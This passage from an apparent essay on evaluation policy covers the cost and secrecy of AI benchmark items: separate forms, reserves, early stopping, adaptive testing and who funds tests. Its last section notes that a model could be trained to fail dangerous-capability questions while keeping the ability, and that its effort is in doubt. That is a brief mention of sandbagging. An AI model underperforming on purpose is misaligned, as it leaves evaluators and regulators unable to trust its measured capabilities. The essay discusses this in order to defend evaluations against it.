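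All three policies require the same 9,240 answers a year, which are cheap to obtain for ordinary questions. Even the most expensive model on *NitiBench+*, the Thai law test, cost $1.736 per item. At that rate, all 24 tests would cost about $16,000 a year.

Agents cost more to test because they take many steps on each task. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, while a pass through a version with images can cost over $2,200. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. Tasks that take hours cost much more. A full run of the 77 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) costs between $285 and $30,581, depending on the model, and an average task costs $48.41.

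At that average, running 24 tests of 385 tasks would cost about $447,000, more than the cost of the items in use under the four-use policy. An evaluator with ARC Prize's limit of $10,000 per run could afford only 206 tasks, which would widen the margin of error from 5 points to 6.8. For long agent tasks, the running cost may therefore limit test size before the supply of unseen items does.

### Keeping forms separate

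An evaluator with 770 items could keep them in one bank and draw 385 at random for each test. Human exams often work this way, but a company that logs its API calls keeps every question it receives. After one test, half the bank would be in its log, so on average half the items in the next test would already be there. After three tests, the log would contain about seven-eighths of the bank.

With two separate forms, the company has half of the bank after the first test and no more than that after the third. If the first form leaks, the evaluator can switch to the second, which is still unseen, whereas a leak from the mixed bank would affect every later test. The evaluator can also compare a model's scores on the two forms to help confirm a suspected leak.

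NAEP replaces a typical set of about 200 items over four rounds, so it needs about 50 new ones each time. This leaves plenty of anchor items for comparing results between years. If an AI evaluator did the same, the company being tested would already have seen three-quarters of the items. It is safer to replace the whole form and measure the difference in difficulty between the old and new forms using models that run on the evaluator's own machine.

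The forms also need separate storage and passwords. If one folder holds the whole stock, one mistaken upload can expose a year's work. Answer keys should be stored apart from the forms, because a company that logs only the questions still has to work out the answers before it can train on them.

### How much reserve is enough?

*NitiBench+* divides its 1,670 items into a hidden test of 500, a public set of 498 and a reserve of 672, which is meant to replace the hidden test if it leaks. The reserve is larger than the hidden test, but it has two weaknesses.

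The first problem is an uneven supply of items. The hidden test uses 29 or 30 items from each of 17 areas of law, and the public set has the same design. Adding a third such set would require a total of at least 87 items per area, but eight areas have fewer, and securities and finance has only 56. After a leak, the makers would have to write new items for about half the areas or accept a test with a different balance of areas.

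The second weakness is that outside companies' models have already processed the reserve. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 extracted the facts, questions and answers from court decisions. Thirteen open models then answered all 1,670 items on local machines, but a panel of commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI graded the answers. Unless those companies kept none of the data, the developers of the leading models on the leaderboard already have the unpublished reserve. An evaluator can avoid this by building and grading its reserve with people, or with open models on its own computers.

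A reserve also has to match the form it would replace. *FrontierScience* (2026) describes a test whose makers collected more than 700 questions, published 160, and held back the rest to track contamination. But experts chose the published questions as a "gold set". The held-back questions may therefore be less polished or differ in difficulty, so a gap in scores between the two sets would not clearly indicate a leak. Evaluators can avoid this problem by randomly assigning finished items within each topic to the active form or the reserve.

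One spare form is usually enough in the worked example. With a 2% chance of a leak at each of 24 uses, the chance of two or more leaks in a year is about 8%. The spare helps only if the evaluator notices the first leak, and the evaluator has to write another spare as soon as it starts using this one.

### Comparing models on the same items

Many decisions require only a comparison between two models. If both take the same *n* items, only the items that exactly one of them solves help show which is better. The standard error of the gap between their scores is about √(*s*/*n*), where *s* is the share of such items.

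If two models each solve about 70% of items and take different forms, measuring the gap between them to within 5 points requires 646 items in each form, or 1,292 in total. If they take the same form and *s*, the share of items that only one of them solves, is 20%, 308 items are enough. If *s* is 10%, as it might be for two versions of one model, 154 are enough.

Never reusing an item rules out this saving, because no two models share a form. With 385 items, the margin of error on the gap between these two models would be 6.5 points. Giving all the developers the same form reduces it to 4.5 points, so the policy that uses fewer items also makes comparisons more precise. The evaluator can compare a developer's new model with its old one by running both on the new form. This requires no extra items and gives the developer nothing it would not have received anyway.

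### Stopping early

An evaluator who sends items in batches can stop when the answer is clear, and the unsent items remain unseen. Suppose a buyer will use a model only if it solves more than 70% of tasks. The evaluator divides the 385 items into four batches of about 96 and checks the score after each one. Each check adds a chance that random variation will lead to the wrong conclusion. To keep the total risk at 5%, the evaluator requires the score to differ from 70% by at least 2.5 standard errors at each check, instead of the usual 1.96.

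If the model solves 90% of the first batch, the standard error is 3.1 points and the lower limit is about 82%, so the evaluator can stop with 289 items unsent. A model that solves 72% would go through all four batches, and the result would still be inconclusive. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient testing, likewise finds that models close in ability may need almost the full test.

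The evaluator should send the batches to every company in the same order. The first batch is then exposed most often and the last one seldom. With a random order, each company would receive a different part of the stock, and soon hardly any of it would be unseen.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian method for deciding during a test whether the evaluator has enough data. The method does not need earlier models' answers to the items, so it works on new tests. To rank several models, *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) proposes testing close competitors on more items than models whose scores clearly differ.

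Some ways of stopping early save money but don't keep test items secret. *EarlyEval* predicts, before an agent finishes a task, whether it will succeed. By then the company already has the task description, so the item is as exposed as it would be after a full run.

### Choosing items to suit the model

An adaptive test needs fewer items because it chooses ones near the AI model's level. In the Rasch model from the previous section, the information an item provides is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the AI model's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only 0.0475 when *p* is 95%, so one well-matched item provides about as much information as five easy ones.

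Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built a system called ATLAS on this principle. It also allows for lucky guesses and for differences in how sharply items separate strong models from weak ones:

1. It starts with an item of middling difficulty and estimates the model's ability from the answer.
2. It finds the five unused items that would provide the most information at that ability, and picks one of them at random.
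3. It updates the estimate after each answer.
4. It stops when the estimate is precise enough, after at least 30 items and at most 500.

On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, ATLAS used an average of 41 items from a bank of 5,600. The paper reports using up to 90% fewer items, but that is relative to giving the whole bank, which few evaluators need to do. Random selection is a more informative baseline. With about 30 items, ATLAS predicted models' full scores on three benchmarks with average errors of 2.1 to 5.0 points, while 100 random items gave errors of 2.1 to 4.9 points. Adaptive selection therefore needed about two-thirds fewer items for similar accuracy.

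If 40 items were enough for each of the 24 tests, the evaluator could avoid all reuse with 960 items, costing $480,000. But ATLAS needs difficulty estimates to choose items, and its estimates came from the answers of more than 3,000 models to every item. A new secret bank has no such answers, and collecting them from commercial models would expose the whole bank. The evaluator could safely collect them from open models on its own machine, if those models can solve some of the hard items.

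Estimates of difficulty also go out of date. When Li and colleagues set up ATLAS with models released before May 2024 and tested it on later ones, its average error in estimating ability was 31% to 50% higher than in their ordinary trial. Ling and colleagues point out that after a large jump in model ability, choosing items at random can work about as well as methods that depend on older models' answers.

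Adaptive tests also overuse their best items. Two random selections of 41 items from 5,600 would share less than 1% of their items. Any two models' ATLAS tests shared 11–23% on average, depending on the benchmark, even though the system picks at random among the five most informative items. The most informative items therefore reach the most companies, and if they leak, the test will keep using them. Limiting each item's exposure, as the Sympson–Hetter method does, spreads use more evenly but gives up some of the saving in items.

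For a leaderboard, where developers may dispute a rank, a shared form is easier to defend than 24 different sets of questions. Adaptive selection is better suited to an evaluator's private screening, particularly when the evaluator has a large bank of inexpensive items and good data on their difficulty.

### Which decisions need unseen items?

An unseen item is worth using only if the result could change what somebody does. Epstein applied this idea in the plan for AusClinBench, the test of Australian clinical rules, by setting a pass mark for the leading model before the first run. The models would fail if the whole confidence interval fell below the mark and pass if it fell above. If the interval crossed the mark, the plan called for more items.

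The best model scored 92.7% on 137 items, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. Epstein had raised the pass mark from 90% to 95% after seeing earlier results, but the interval includes both marks. If the score stayed at 92.7%, it would take about 490 items to show that the model falls short of 95%. About 20 items would have been enough to show this for Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 54.7%. By this logic, an evaluator would use most of its new items on the leading models and very few on those clearly below the mark.

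Public items can do much of this sorting. Exposure normally raises scores, so a model that fails on public items would almost certainly fail on unseen ones of the same difficulty. A pass on public items is much weaker evidence, so unseen items are useful for testing the models that pass. Public items are also enough for checking that the software works, choosing a prompt, or seeing whether a minor update has broken something.

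Suppose three of each developer's six annual releases are minor updates that no buyer or regulator will act on. If the evaluator tests these only on public items, the second policy requires three forms instead of six and saves $577,500. The evaluator should announce in advance what counts as a minor update, or developers will argue about it after they see their public scores.

A form that three competitors have already received is good enough for ranking models that are 20 points apart. But if a contract or release decision depends on whether a model passes a fixed mark, and the model is near that mark, the evaluator should use a form that nobody has received.

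### Publishing or selling expired items

A used form still has value if the evaluator publishes it, because other researchers can look for errors in the items, study why models fail and test their own methods. Stricter limits on reuse also give the public more of this data, and sooner. Under the second policy, the evaluator can publish a form as soon as all four developers have taken it, which releases 2,310 items a year. Under the four-use policy, the evaluator has to wait for months and releases only 770.

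Publishing expired items lets developers practise on them, and if the same writers produce the next form, that practice may raise scores on it too. The evaluator can reduce this effect by varying the formats and the writers.

The prices that Barber and Denain collected give a rough idea of what expired items are worth as training data. At $200 each, 2,310 items would bring in $462,000, or 40% of what they cost to write. The real figure would probably be lower, because four likely buyers may already have the questions in their logs and developers want tasks that a model sometimes fails. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a task may no longer be worth training on at a pass rate of about 70%, so few developers will want to buy a form that has expired because models solve most of it.

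Selling test items also creates a conflict of interest. An exclusive deal costs about four to five times as much as an ordinary one, so the evaluator could earn the most by selling one developer practice material that its competitors lack. An evaluator may face this conflict even if it doesn't sell its own test items. Mercor keeps most of the tasks in *The AI Productivity Index* private, but licenses more than 50,000 other tasks written by the same network of experts. Publishing items for free gives every developer the same material, which matters more than the income to an evaluator that depends on its reputation.

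### Equal treatment and who pays

An evaluator with a limited stock of unseen tests has to ration them. ARC Prize says it doesn't verify every submission because of cost, staff time and the need to limit exposure. Rationing can favour well-known companies, so the evaluator should publish its rule for choosing models and give each developer the same number of tests. If it can't test everyone in the same week, it should also rotate the order, because the developer tested last is most likely to benefit from a leak.

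The way an evaluator selects items can also favour some developers. *FrontierScience* discarded some questions that OpenAI's internal models answered correctly, so it expected the test to be biased against those models. An evaluator can avoid this by screening items with people or with models that won't appear in the ranking.

Under the second policy, adding a fifth developer requires no new items. If the evaluator never reused an item, it would need 2,310 more, which would cost over $1.1 million. A developer who wants twelve tests a year instead of six would increase the cost even under the second policy, so it is reasonable to charge that developer for the extra forms.

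Deciding who pays for the rest is harder. Buyers, regulators and developers all benefit from a score they can believe, whether or not they helped pay for it, so each has a reason to let someone else pay. Epoch AI approached several potential funders for FrontierMath before OpenAI paid for it.

Developers can easily afford to pay for tests. The second policy with a reserve costs about $56,000 per test. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments, and the evaluator's annual budget would be about 0.13% of that. The danger is that a developer's money also buys ownership of the items or access to them, as it did with FrontierMath. Charging every developer a flat fee before the test, regardless of score, would fund new items without giving anyone ownership or access. Developers could still threaten to leave if they dislike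 their results, so the evaluator needs some income that doesn't depend on them.

Funding for unseen tests can come from donations, which ARC Prize relies on, or from public money, which has long paid for tests in education. The US government spends about $16.3 million a year on NAEP's contract for developing items, enough to pay for the second policy with a reserve twelve times over. If governments intend to rely on the scores when they buy or regulate AI systems, they have good reason to fund at least the reserve, which is hard to sell to a sponsor because it produces no results in a normal year.

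### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power station must also stay secret because their questions, and especially their answers, may be dangerous in themselves. The evaluator can't publish an expired form or sell it as training data, so it recovers nothing from its stock. It also has to protect or destroy the expired items, and few people have the expertise and clearance to check them for errors. A second public institute could do this checking and use the items to test models from developers who have not received them.

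The usual rule about public items also fails for tests of dangerous capabilities. Unlike on an ordinary test, a low score is the good result, and a developer who has the questions could train the model to refuse or fail them while it keeps the ability. A low score on exposed items therefore warrants distrust. A high score may also be wrong if the answers leaked into the training data, but that error would at least lead to caution.

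A margin of 5 points is the wrong target for these tests as well. If a model gives no dangerous help on any of 385 items, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate on similar items is below 0.8%. With the same result, 59 items would be enough to show that the rate is below 5%. But an average over many topics can hide the one topic in which the model is dangerous, so each serious topic needs its own set of items. Adaptive selection is also a poor fit, because it picks the items that best measure general ability and may skip the dangerous topic.

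Five topics with 59 items each make 295 items per form. At an assumed $4,000 an item for scarce experts, one form costs $1.18 million, and six forms a year would cost about $7 million. Sealed execution is therefore most valuable here. If an enclave keeps the questions from the developer, one form can serve many models, and the money saved by avoiding a single replacement could pay for a good deal of engineering and legal work. If the developer won't accept an enclave, the evaluator should keep these forms for models that have already done well on harmless tests of related skills, such as planning laboratory work or finding ordinary software bugs. A model that can't do those tasks is unlikely to manage the dangerous ones, provided the evaluator has reason to think it was trying.
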